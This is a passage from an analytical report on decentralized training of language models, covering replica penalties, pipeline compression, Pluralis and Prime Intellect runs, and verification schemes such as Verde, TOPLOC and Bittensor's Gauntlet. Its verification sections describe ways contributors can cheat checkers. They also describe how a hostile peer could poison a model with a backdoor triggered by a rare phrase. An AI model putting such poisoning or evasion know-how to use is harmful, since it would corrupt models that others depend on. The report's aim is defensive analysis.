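Controlled experiments measure that effect better. Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas. For each size, they used the same total amount of data regardless of the number of replicas. More replicas generally meant a higher loss, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest of these models and 1.1% higher for the largest. They also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, but with no more than four replicas.

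These percentages look small, but loss falls so slowly with scale that making up even 1% takes a lot of computing. Charles and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L with N parameters and M replicas:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To keep L the same with more replicas, a developer has to increase N in proportion to M^(0.0116/0.0985), or about M^0.118. Each model received 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with N², or about M^0.236. Training with eight replicas therefore takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training with one. Epoch AI, using the same paper, puts the factor at 1.5. At that factor, a run with eight replicas would waste a third of its compute, since one replica could reach the same quality with two-thirds as much.

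Epoch AI extends this to 10,000 replicas and arrives at a factor of 6. It does not show the calculation, but the number follows if every eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43,

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

The formula from Charles and colleagues gives nearly 9 instead. Either figure would be a heavy burden on a network already short of chips, but neither is reliable. Both are extrapolated from experiments with at most eight replicas to 1,250 times as many. Both also assume that the percentage penalty is the same for models of every size, although the experiments show that it shrinks as models grow. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the measured gap to ordinary training corresponds to a factor of only about 1.25. When Charles and colleagues tested four kinds of formula on held-back results, the one used here was the least accurate.

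Tests with more replicas give mixed evidence. Sarfi and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train their 512-million-parameter model with up to 32 replicas, at which point the loss was 7% higher than with ordinary training. By the same conversion, closing that gap would take about four times the compute, twice what Epoch AI's rule predicts for 32 replicas. But the replicas merged only every 50 steps, and the model was small. With 16 replicas, the loss penalty fell from 4.1% for this model to 0.9% for one with 2 billion parameters.

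*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, November 2026) reported the best result so far with many replicas. After every step, each peer sends a selection of its parameter values to a new, randomly chosen group of peers, which average them with their own. The peers never all merge together. In simulations with a 134-million-parameter model, going from 8 to 128 replicas raised the loss by 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for an earlier method in which peers exchange full models.

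SPICE does not yet solve the problem for slow connections. To get this result, Cagnasso and colleagues had each peer contact half of the others and send 3.125% of its parameters to each. With 128 replicas, each peer sends 64 × 3.125%, or twice the size of the model, at every step, which is about as much as in ordinary data parallelism.

| Test | Parameters | Steps between exchanges | Replicas | Loss above ordinary training |
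|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues | 35 million | 30 | 8 | 3.9% |
| DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 30 | 8 | 1.1% |
| DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 30 | 4 | 0.3% |
| SparseLoCo, Sarfi and colleagues | 512 million | 50 | 32 | 7.1% |
| SparseLoCo, Sarfi and colleagues | 2 billion | 50 | 16 | 0.9% |
| SPICE, Cagnasso and colleagues | 134 million | 1 | 128 | 1.9% |

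A frontier training run on home connections would need to combine a large model, hundreds of replicas and infrequent merging. Nobody has published a test that combines all three. Covenant-72B merged at most 20 replicas at a time.

The penalty depends on the number of replicas, not the number of chips. With one replica per server or cluster, 100,000 chips would make 12,500 replicas in servers of eight, but only 100 in clusters of 1,000. An organiser who wants the best model from a given number of chips therefore has a technical reason to prefer a few large contributors to many small ones.

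### What large companies gain

A company that owns all its sites can avoid most of these losses by paying for better connections. Epoch AI's scenario for a 10-gigawatt training run has data centres near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and synchronise after every step, about every five seconds. They would need links of 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the speed of a home upload, to finish each exchange in under a quarter of a second.

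Epoch AI estimated that the network linking the data centres would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building them. In the worst case, exchanging data between sites would add five days to a 100-day run. With connections like these, a company can spread a run over many sites without using DiLoCo. Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer a single campus wherever they could get enough electricity, because more sites mean more permits and more things that can fail.

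DiLoCo's descendants can also help these companies reduce the waiting that a single fault can cause, as in Meta's Llama 3 run. This waiting gets worse as the number of chips grows. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed most of it by dividing the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains a replica of the model at its own speed and sends fragments of it to a central program called the syncer. Once a minimum number of learners have sent their versions of a fragment, the syncer waits a little longer for others if there is time to spare, then merges them. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.

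In a simulated system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary training did so 58% of the time, even though it could continue without the failed parts. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions scored about the same on text and images with either method. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

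The same design lets a company combine old and new chips, or borrow idle ones for part of a run. In one test, temporarily quadrupling the number of learners while training a 2-billion-parameter model cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training with the same extra chips. Large companies therefore have their own reasons to improve these methods, and open networks benefit when the companies publish the results. Prime Intellect, for example, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1.

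However, an open network could not simply copy Google's version, which the Decoupled DiLoCo Team designed for learners under one owner. The syncer relies on each learner's report of how much text it has processed, so a stranger who exaggerated that figure would gain more influence over the model.

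## How small machines can share a large model

A DiLoCo peer must store every parameter of the model, along with the values its optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates) keeps for each one. Almost every privately owned computer has too little memory to do this for a large model, and reducing network traffic does not solve that problem.

### What a full replica needs

The most common optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. At 4 bytes per number, a parameter takes 4 bytes and its averages another 8. Figures from Pluralis, the start-up behind Pluralis-8B, agree with this. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, puts one layer of a 7.5-billion-parameter model at about 800 megabytes, or 2.4 gigabytes with the optimizer's figures. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs

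(72 × 10⁹) × 12 bytes = 864 gigabytes

DiLoCo adds 8 bytes per parameter for the old parameters and the momentum, which brings the total to

(72 × 10⁹) × 20 bytes = 1,440 gigabytes

An RTX 4090, an expensive consumer graphics card, has 24 gigabytes of memory, a sixtieth of that amount. The eight B200s that Covenant AI expected from each participant have roughly 1,500 gigabytes together, so the requirement seems to come from the method's need for memory as much as from a preference for rich contributors.

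An owner can move some of the data into the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper, as Pluralis does with the optimizer's figures. But the graphics card still needs the parameters. Even at 2 bytes each, they fill 144 gigabytes, six times the card's memory, and swapping them in and out piece by piece would slow the card badly.

Alternatively, each machine can hold only part of the model. Some models consist largely of specialised blocks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang et al., 2026) saves memory by placing different experts on different machines. Pluralis instead divides the model by layers, and has tested this with the public.

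### Passing work from layer to layer

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, adjusts it and hands it on. Engineers call these lists activations. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds one or more consecutive layers, known as a stage, and a batch of text travels through the stages and back:

1. The first machine turns the text into activations and sends them to a machine that holds the next stage.
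2. Each machine applies its layers and sends on the result. The last one predicts the next tokens and measures the loss.
3. The last machine calculates the gradient for its own parameters. It also calculates how the loss would change with each activation it received, and sends those figures back.
4. Each earlier machine uses them to calculate its own gradient, then sends the corresponding figures to the stage before it.

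Several batches can move through the stages at once, so a machine does not have to sit idle while the others work. Several machines can also hold copies of the same stage and split its work, as long as they average their copies from time to time.

The difficulty is that activations are large and the machines exchange them constantly. In Pluralis-8B, each token's list had 5,120 numbers, and one piece of text had 4,096 tokens. Sending its activations uncompressed from one stage to the next would take

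4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

or 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second. According to Avraham and colleagues, a contributor's card typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to process that piece, so it would have spent over nine-tenths of its time waiting.

Larger models make this ratio better. Max Ryabinin and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, when they published SWARM, a method for running a pipeline on unreliable machines. As Epoch AI summarises the observation, widening a model increases communication in proportion to the width but computation in proportion to its square. A stage with L layers of width d has about 12 × L × d² parameters and performs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token on the way forward, but sends only d numbers. The computing done per number sent is

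2 × 12 × L × d² / d = 24 × L × d

For four layers of width 5,120, that comes to about 490,000 FLOP. Doubling the width would double this to 980,000, so a card of the same speed would need only half the bandwidth to stay busy.

This helps only up to a point. Faster cards finish their work sooner, so they need more bandwidth. A bigger model may also need more stages, because each card's memory is fixed, and every extra stage adds another delay. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model would need at least 36 cards of 24 gigabytes to hold a single copy, or fewer if owners moved the optimizer's data into ordinary memory.

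### Squeezing the activations

Width alone would not have been enough for a model of 8 billion parameters, so Pluralis also compresses the activations. This is harder than compressing the pseudo-gradients in DiLoCo. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that errors in separately computed gradients can cancel when the replicas average the gradients. But an error in an activation goes straight into the next layer's calculation, and further errors add to it.

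Pluralis avoids the errors by restricting what the layers can produce. In the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running total. If every layer's output has to be a combination of the same 51 patterns, each 5,120 numbers long, then the running total is also a combination of those patterns, apart from a fixed part that both machines can work out for themselves. In mathematical terms, the activations without that fixed part stay in a 51-dimensional subspace. The sender needs to transmit only 51 numbers per token, one for each pattern, and the receiver can rebuild all 5,120 from them. The same method works for the numbers sent back.

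This makes messages about 100 times smaller without losing information, because the model never produces anything outside the subspace. *Subspace Networks* (2025), the Pluralis paper that introduced the method, reports that models with billions of parameters trained as well over 80-megabit connections as over 100-gigabit links in a data centre. *SENTINEL* (2026) puts the plausible minimum speed at about 60 megabits per second, which is also Epoch AI's figure for typical home upload speed.

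Restricting parameters to a subspace makes the model less flexible. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. In the original version of the method, the optimizer had to push the parameters back into the subspace after every update, which *Learned Subspace Compression* calls "intrusive". Avraham and colleagues later built the restriction into the parameters, so an ordinary optimizer works.

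### Volunteers before large models

For *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021), Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, to train a language model on Bengali text. They contributed 91 devices, ranging from home computers to free accounts on cloud platforms. Usually between 15 and 35 were active at once, and the organisers added 16 rented cloud chips. Training took eight days, and a server with eight data-centre chips would have needed nearly twice as long.

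The resulting model sorted Bengali news articles correctly 92% of the time, against 90% for XLM-R, a much larger multilingual model trained on 500 data-centre chips, though XLM-R was slightly better at recognising names. But the Bengali model had only 17 million parameters. Every device held all of them, which at 12 bytes per parameter takes about 200 megabytes. The design also reused the same parameters in every layer, so the devices had unusually little data to exchange for the amount of computing they did. These features made it a favourable case, and the same devices could not have trained a model with billions of parameters this way.

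### Pluralis's public runs

In September 2025, Pluralis opened a public training run for a model with 7.5 billion parameters, about 440 times as many as the Bengali model. Everything known about this run comes from Pluralis, which was testing its own product. The company had raised $7.6 million by March 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*).

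According to Snewin, 303 participants contributed more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards, many of them on connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Each card held a stage of the model. Separate programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, sent batches through the stages. They gave more work to faster machines and rerouted batches when a machine dropped out. Machines with copies of the same stage compressed their gradients 64-fold and averaged them at every step.

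Machines dropped out constantly, so the averaging often failed. In some rounds, a machine averaged with only a tenth of its peers. Pluralis accepted partial averages instead of repeating the round, and let the copies drift apart somewhat. To bring the copies closer again, the machines averaged a small share of their parameters after every five steps. The trainers at first gave new machines priority to measure their speed, so slow machines that kept joining and leaving took work from fast ones until Pluralis moved new machines to the back of the queue.

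After a little over three weeks, the model had trained on 36 billion tokens and reached a loss of 2.75, close to that of a run Pluralis did in the ordinary way for comparison. The total was

6 × (7.5 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Over three weeks, this averages about 20,000 tokens, or 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, per second. Two H100s at half their top speed could have done the same. The 1,700 cards were probably never all active at once, but this is still very little computation for so much hardware. The model was also trained on only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of what Charles and colleagues used in their experiments, so matching the comparison run's loss does not mean that the model was good.

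Pluralis-8B, trained in May and June 2026, processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Its training used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, 19 times as much as the first run and about a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

| Pluralis run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
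| September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

One reason for the improvement was that machines with copies of the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while training continued, instead of exchanging gradients at every step. For each unit of computing power in the pool, the run processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary H100 cluster would. It also survived constant turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When many contributors left at the same moment, the loss rose briefly and then recovered without anyone stepping in.

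The final loss was 2.41. Pluralis's comparison run in a cluster did slightly better, but it covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. It used the same restricted design and partial averaging, so it shows that unreliable machines did little damage, but not how much the restrictions themselves reduced quality at this size.

Pluralis-8B was also less of a volunteer effort than the number of contributors suggests. Pluralis admitted at most about 60 outside machines at a time and ran 44 of its own. Its machines handled all of the first and last stages, did all the averaging and held copies of every stage in between, so Pluralis had the whole model while each contributor saw only a fragment. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

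Most of the contributors were not people with gaming computers either. Each needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download connection. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 703-megabit connection, which seems more like a rented server than a home computer. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs mix home computers with machines from cloud companies and rental marketplaces.

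Of the 612 internet addresses that applied to join Pluralis's run, 404 never got in, nearly always because the run was full. Adding machines to a stage means more copies to keep in sync, so Avraham and colleagues left the last stage short of computing power, although it was holding up all the others. In smaller experiments, training slowed markedly whenever fewer than about 85% of the machines completed an averaging round. Dividing the model therefore solves the memory problem, but each stage still incurs the penalty for having many copies.

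The 13-billion-parameter run of September 2026 tested a change to one of the more centralised parts of the design, having machines pass activations directly to one another instead of sending everything through the trainers.

### Reinforcement learning divides more easily

All of this concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in further phases, together called post-training. One of these, reinforcement learning, suits scattered machines much better.

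In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, a program scores them, and the developer compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. An update makes the model more likely to produce the better attempts and less likely to produce the others. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

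Generating the attempts takes most of the time, and the machines doing it never need to communicate with each other. Each machine needs a recent copy of the model and returns a modest amount of text with its scores. Epoch AI reports that the copy can be two to five updates old, so machines can download a new version while still working with the last one. They also need less memory because they don't store gradients or optimizer state. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes to run at 2 bytes per parameter, compared with 384 gigabytes to train. Even 64 gigabytes is too much for one consumer card unless the owner stores the parameters less precisely or splits the model.

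Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a small Pluralis run that needed little from each machine. Fourteen Macs in four countries ran a model with 8.3 billion parameters to generate attempts at answering biomedical questions by searching research papers, while a single B200 in a data centre updated the model. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, which remained in use throughout. The Macs stored each parameter in one byte, so the whole model took about 9 gigabytes. Most updates were too small to change a parameter at that precision, so the B200 sent only the parameters that changed. This cut each download to about 90 megabytes, which takes about seven seconds on a 100-megabit connection. The share of correct answers on unseen questions rose from 29% to 63%.

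The largest decentralized run of this kind has been Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which started from QwQ-32B, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes that generated attempts, which together used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. The nodes may have had far fewer owners, since the paper's acknowledgements name 18 contributors of computing.

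Kryś and colleagues cite independent benchmarking by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. They say the cause is unclear, because the same tests raised doubts about reinforcement learning methods in general. QwQ-32B had also already been through reasoning training, which may have left little to gain. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that hundreds of scattered machines can supply attempts for reinforcement learning, but only weak evidence that this produces a better model.

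Prime Intellect did its next large run in a conventional cluster. In November 2025 it announced INTELLECT-3, a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says the model was trained on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Training started from GLM-4.5 Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The technical report *INTELLECT-3* (2025) says that the model beat Z.ai's finished version of GLM-4.5 Air on every benchmark in Prime Intellect's own tests. Epoch AI takes this success as a sign that larger decentralized runs will follow. It could equally be taken as a sign against them, because Prime Intellect was founded on decentralized training but chose a cluster once it wanted a competitive model.

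Since then, Prime Intellect has turned its training software into Lab, a managed service for customers to train their own models. It announced Lab in February 2026 and opened it to everyone in May. Nous Research has stayed closer to the original idea. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents a 36-billion-parameter model whose post-training took place entirely on the company's Psyche network, over the open internet. The company says the model nearly matches its earlier model of twice the size. The machines were in data centres, so the run shows that separate sites can post-train a model together but provides little evidence about home computers.

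This form of reinforcement learning also needs somebody to run central machines that train the model, although the attempts it learns from can come from anywhere. Miahi's Macs all depended on one B200, which held the authoritative version of the model. A regulator who found the B200's operator could have stopped the run without tracing any of the Macs.

### Starting from someone else's model

INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 all began with a model that another company had published for download. This spares a group the most expensive part of the work. DeepSeek v3, whose parameters anyone can download, uses about 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

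6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek v3 took nearly seven times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, and a newcomer can build on DeepSeek v3 for free. Under the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models, the limit for doing so is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A network could therefore use twice Covenant-72B's training compute to improve DeepSeek v3 without becoming the model's new provider.

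Downloading a model does not remove the memory problem. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) cites Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that Reflection AI released in October 2026. Storing Beam at 2 bytes per parameter takes about a terabyte, and training all of it in the usual way would take six. Pluralis's compression can't be applied directly to such a model, because it relies on restrictions that ordinary models lack. Pluralis is working on a way to adapt existing models across scattered machines without changing their design.

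The greater weakness is dependence on the company that released the base model. Pluralis' *A Third Path* argues that open AI exists only because rich companies give their parameters away, and that outsiders cannot see the training data or take part in making the next version. If those companies stopped, the models already published would remain available but fall further behind each year. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training would matter most then, as a replacement for the models companies no longer released. The groups would have to do large-scale pretraining themselves, the part of training scattered machines have so far done least well.

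## How open networks pay and check strangers

A Bitcoin miner cannot fake a winning guess, because anyone can check it with one calculation. No such test exists for a pseudo-gradient, a list of numbers that can run to billions of entries. One produced carelessly or dishonestly can look much like one produced honestly. The obvious check is to repeat the training steps behind it, which takes as much computation as the original work. A network that pays strangers for training therefore needs a check that takes much less computation than the training itself.

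The judge has to catch both cheating and sabotage. A lazy peer might train for fewer steps than it claims, copy a pseudo-gradient that another peer has just uploaded, or register under several names and submit the same work under each. A hostile peer might try to ruin the model or plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

### Proving the work or repeating it

In principle, an open network could check a stranger's work with a cryptographic proof, a short piece of data showing that a computer ran a given program correctly. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the program, but producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself, according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). *Verde* cites a model with 125 million parameters for which proving a single training step took about 15 minutes. Covenant-72B has nearly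 600 times as many parameters. Training is much harder to prove than inference (running a finished model) because it takes so long, each step builds on the last, and many steps involve random choices, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that take less work because they show only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on data that an auditor picks. The work is the same however many steps the training took. But these proofs don't show which contributors helped, and a network that pays its contributors needs that information.

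Verde, which Arun and colleagues developed mainly at the company Gensyn, relies on repetition instead. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee settles the dispute:

1. Each provider has saved the state of the model at intervals. It sends the referee a hash of each state, a short code that changes if any number in the state changes.
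2. The referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ. The providers rerun that interval and save more often, until they reach the exact training step where they diverged.
3. They compare hashes for every operation within that step and find the first one that differs.
4. The referee carries out that one operation and learns who was wrong.

The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model would take. But the providers have done all the work at least twice, and the method requires honest providers to get identical results down to the last digit. Normally they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, so Verde forces them all to use the same one. For a billion-parameter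 model on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, this added about 60% to the cost of training. The total is then

2 × 1.6 = 3.2

times the cost of ordinary training. A network that treated every contribution this way would lose more than two-thirds of its computing power to checking. The method also fails if all the providers of a job are dishonest, which is hard to rule out when one owner can register under many names.

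Spot checks take less computation than repeating all of the training. In a method called Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves the model at intervals and a verifier repeats only some of the stretches in between, such as those where the parameters changed most. Arun and colleagues object that such methods give no firm guarantee and that other researchers have shown practical attacks on them. They consider these methods suitable only for low-value work.

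### Fingerprints of generated text

Checking is much easier in reinforcement learning, where most contributors only run the model to generate attempts at problems. Generating text takes a separate pass through the model for each token. A checker who has the finished text can run all of it through the model in a single pass, which can be up to 100 times faster.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method from Prime Intellect's researchers, builds on this difference. The contributor's machine records a fingerprint of the model's activations while it generates text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, and storing them for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest numbers, once every 32 tokens, and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the text through the correct model and compares the largest values with the fingerprint.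 The method allows small differences because chips round differently, and it uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

For a 13-billion-parameter model, making a TOPLOC fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. With zkLLM, a cryptographic method, each token would take 986 seconds to prove and 803 to check, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. In tests on A100s and consumer RTX 4090s, TOPLOC distinguished different models, altered prompts and two levels of numerical precision without error. Ong and colleagues expect subtle changes, such as a slightly retrained model, to be harder to detect. TOPLOC also can't detect a contributor who generates the text with a small model and then runs it once through the large one to get a valid fingerprint.

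Prime Intellect used TOPLOC for INTELLECT-2, its reinforcement learning run with open entry, and added checks for several ways to cheat. *INTELLECT-2* reports that text from a small model tends to contain tokens to which the large model assigns a very low probability, so validators looked for those. Contributors could also save work by ending answers early, so validators rejected any answer that ended before the length limit unless the model had given at least a 10% probability to ending there. To prevent contributors from picking easy problems, the software selected the problems based on the machine's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted.

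Fingerprinting slowed the contributors' machines by only about 1%. The validators checked a random sample of the work, usually within a minute, and expelled any machine whose file failed. Random checks can deter cheating even when they are rare. If validators tested one file in ten, a contributor who cheated on every file would survive 20 of them with a probability of only

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Prime Intellect still ran the validators itself, along with the cluster that updated the model and the program that assigned tasks.

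Pretraining offers no such shortcut. A peer already processes each text in a single pass, so a checker who repeats its steps saves nothing.

### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor is a blockchain with its own token, TAO. It consists of subnets, each a separate contest for one kind of work. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. A subnet's creator defines the work and how to score it. Participants called miners do the work (despite the name, it involves no proof-of-work guessing), and validators score it. Validators must lock up tokens as a stake, and a larger stake gives their scores more weight.

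Like Bitcoin, Bittensor caps its supply at 21 million tokens and periodically halves the rate at which it creates them. Miners receive 41% of the tokens that go to a subnet, validators and the people who lend them stake share another 41%, and the subnet's creator gets 18%.

At regular intervals, the software collects the scores and calculates everyone's pay, as Bittensor's *Implementation of the Yuma Consensus Epoch* describes. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake would support, and reduces any higher score to that level. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the rest of the calculation:

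R_j = S₁ × W₁ⱼ + S₂ × W₂ⱼ + …

M_j = R_j / (R₁ + R₂ + …)

S₁ is the first validator's share of the stake, W₁ⱼ is its score for miner j after any reduction, and M_j is the miner's share of the miners' tokens.

Suppose that three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only a quarter of the stake supports 0.9, but 60% supports at least 0.3, so the third validator's score falls to 0.3. The miner's total is

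0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26

Without the reduction it would have been 0.41. The rule stops a validator with little stake from enriching a friend. It doesn't protect against a validator with more than half the stake, because that validator's score alone sets the limit.

According to Bittensor, validators earn more when they agree with the others, again in proportion to stake. Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, because a validator could skip testing and copy other validators' scores unless the network hides them until it is too late to copy. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an empirical analysis of the network, tried a formula meant to tie pay more closely to performance, but for validators it changed the correlations of pay with stake and with performance by only about 0.003.

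None of this checks the work itself. Bittensor combines the validators' opinions, and each subnet needs its own test on which to base them.

### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

Subnet 3 uses a test called Gauntlet, from the team that later trained Covenant-72B, which measures whether a submission makes the model better. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring an exact computation would reject useful work, because participants in an open network may improve on the prescribed computation, for example by processing more text than they have to.

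Training proceeds in rounds of fixed length, and peers upload their pseudo-gradients in a short window at the end of each. The validator then picks a few peers at random. For each one, it measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of the peer's pseudo-gradient, and measures the loss again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β · Δ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ the current parameters, Δ the pseudo-gradient, D the sample and β the scale. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the peer's score is 0.003. A submission that raises the loss gets a negative score.

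The validator never repeats the peer's training, which makes the test cheap. In Covenant-72B, each peer trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round (30 steps of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long). Measuring the loss takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. Four measurements on 100,000 tokens would therefore cost

(4 × 100,000 × 2) / (11.8 million × 6) ≈ 1.1%

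of what the peer spent.

Four measurements are necessary because the validator tests each submission on two samples. Every peer has to train on text that Gauntlet assigns to it for that round. A peer that has done so should lower the loss more on its own text than on other text. One that copied someone else's pseudo-gradient should show no consistent difference. Gauntlet keeps a running record:

μ_new = γ · μ_old + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore_assigned − LossScore_random)

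The sign is +1 if the peer did better on its assigned text and −1 if it did worse, and γ sets how slowly old results lose weight. An honest peer's μ tends to become positive, while a copier's stays near zero.

Raw loss scores vary widely from round to round, and the validator can test only a few peers at a time (five in the first live run). But within a single round, the better contributors usually score better than the others. Gauntlet therefore feeds only the peers' rank order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that can compare players who have rarely played each other. The final score is the rating multiplied by μ, so a copier earns little even if its submissions look good.

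Simpler checks cover a larger group of peers. A peer fails if its upload is missing, outside the window or in the wrong format. It also fails if a few sampled parameters show that its copy of the model differs from the validator's by more than about three updates. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it by about three-quarters.

Gauntlet sets each peer's pay by subtracting the lowest score from that peer's score and squaring the result. If one peer is 0.8 above the lowest and two others are 0.4 above it, the first earns 0.64 units and the other two earn 0.16 each, or 0.32 together. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that an owner with ten chips would combine them into one strong peer. Only the highest-scoring peers enter the merge, each with equal weight. Squaring the scores rewards contributors with a lot of hardware in one place, which works against the wide dispersal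 that would make a network hard to oversee.

A single enormous pseudo-gradient could wreck the model before the validator lowered its sender's score. Gauntlet therefore scales all submissions to a similar size before merging them. In the first live run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, this greatly reduced the influence of bad submissions.

The model performed about as well as one that the team trained in the ordinary way. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text. During the first half of training, the loss fell faster than in the ordinary run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the rewards had led participants to process extra data. They could only estimate how much data the participants used, at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the ordinary run. The result therefore shows that strangers trained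 a decent model for pay, but is only weak evidence about efficiency.

There is less evidence on deliberate attacks. In a simulation with three peers, Gauntlet correctly scored one higher for training on twice the data and another lower for falling behind, but neither was trying to cheat. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape detection. A backdoor seems a likely example, because a peer could lower the loss on ordinary text while also training the model to give a hidden response to a rare phrase.

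Gauntlet also requires every peer to hold the same complete model as the validator. When an earlier version let the copies differ somewhat, the team found it hard to tell whether a poor score came from bad work or from the difference. So Gauntlet would not suit a network like Pluralis's, where each machine holds only a few layers. *SENTINEL* tests a way to check the work at each stage of such a network. This check scored above 90% on F1, which combines the share of bad machines caught with the share of accusations that were correct.

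For Pluralis-8B, Pluralis relied more on controlling contributors' software than on checking their work. Newcomers with outdated parameters spent 400 steps absorbing the others' averages and another 100 doing practice work that did not count. A machine that failed two of its last three averaging rounds shut itself down. Avraham and colleagues write that each machine's weight in the averages depended on how much text it reported processing. These rules work only if contributors run the software unmodified, so the Authorizer inspected it before letting a machine join.

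### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI reported the largest test of Gauntlet in March 2026. An average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and Gauntlet merged an average of 16.9 of these submissions, with a limit of 20 per round. Lidin and colleagues give 70 as the minimum number of peers that contributed at some point, because they counted places in the subnet's register and a place can change hands. The number of independent owners could still be lower than 70, since one owner can hold several places.

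About 31% of the submissions never reached the model:

(24.4 − 16.9) / 24.4 ≈ 31%

Covenant AI wanted a small surplus so that a replacement would be ready whenever a peer dropped out. The limit of 20 can't account for all of the loss, because the average merge was smaller than that, so Gauntlet probably also rejected some work as late, copied or poor. These discarded submissions may well have used more computing power than the validator's calculations did.

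The run took 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each, or about 91 days. The peers spent 94.5% of this time in the computing phase, but that does not mean their chips ran at 94.5% of top speed. Spreading the training compute over the run and the merged peers gives

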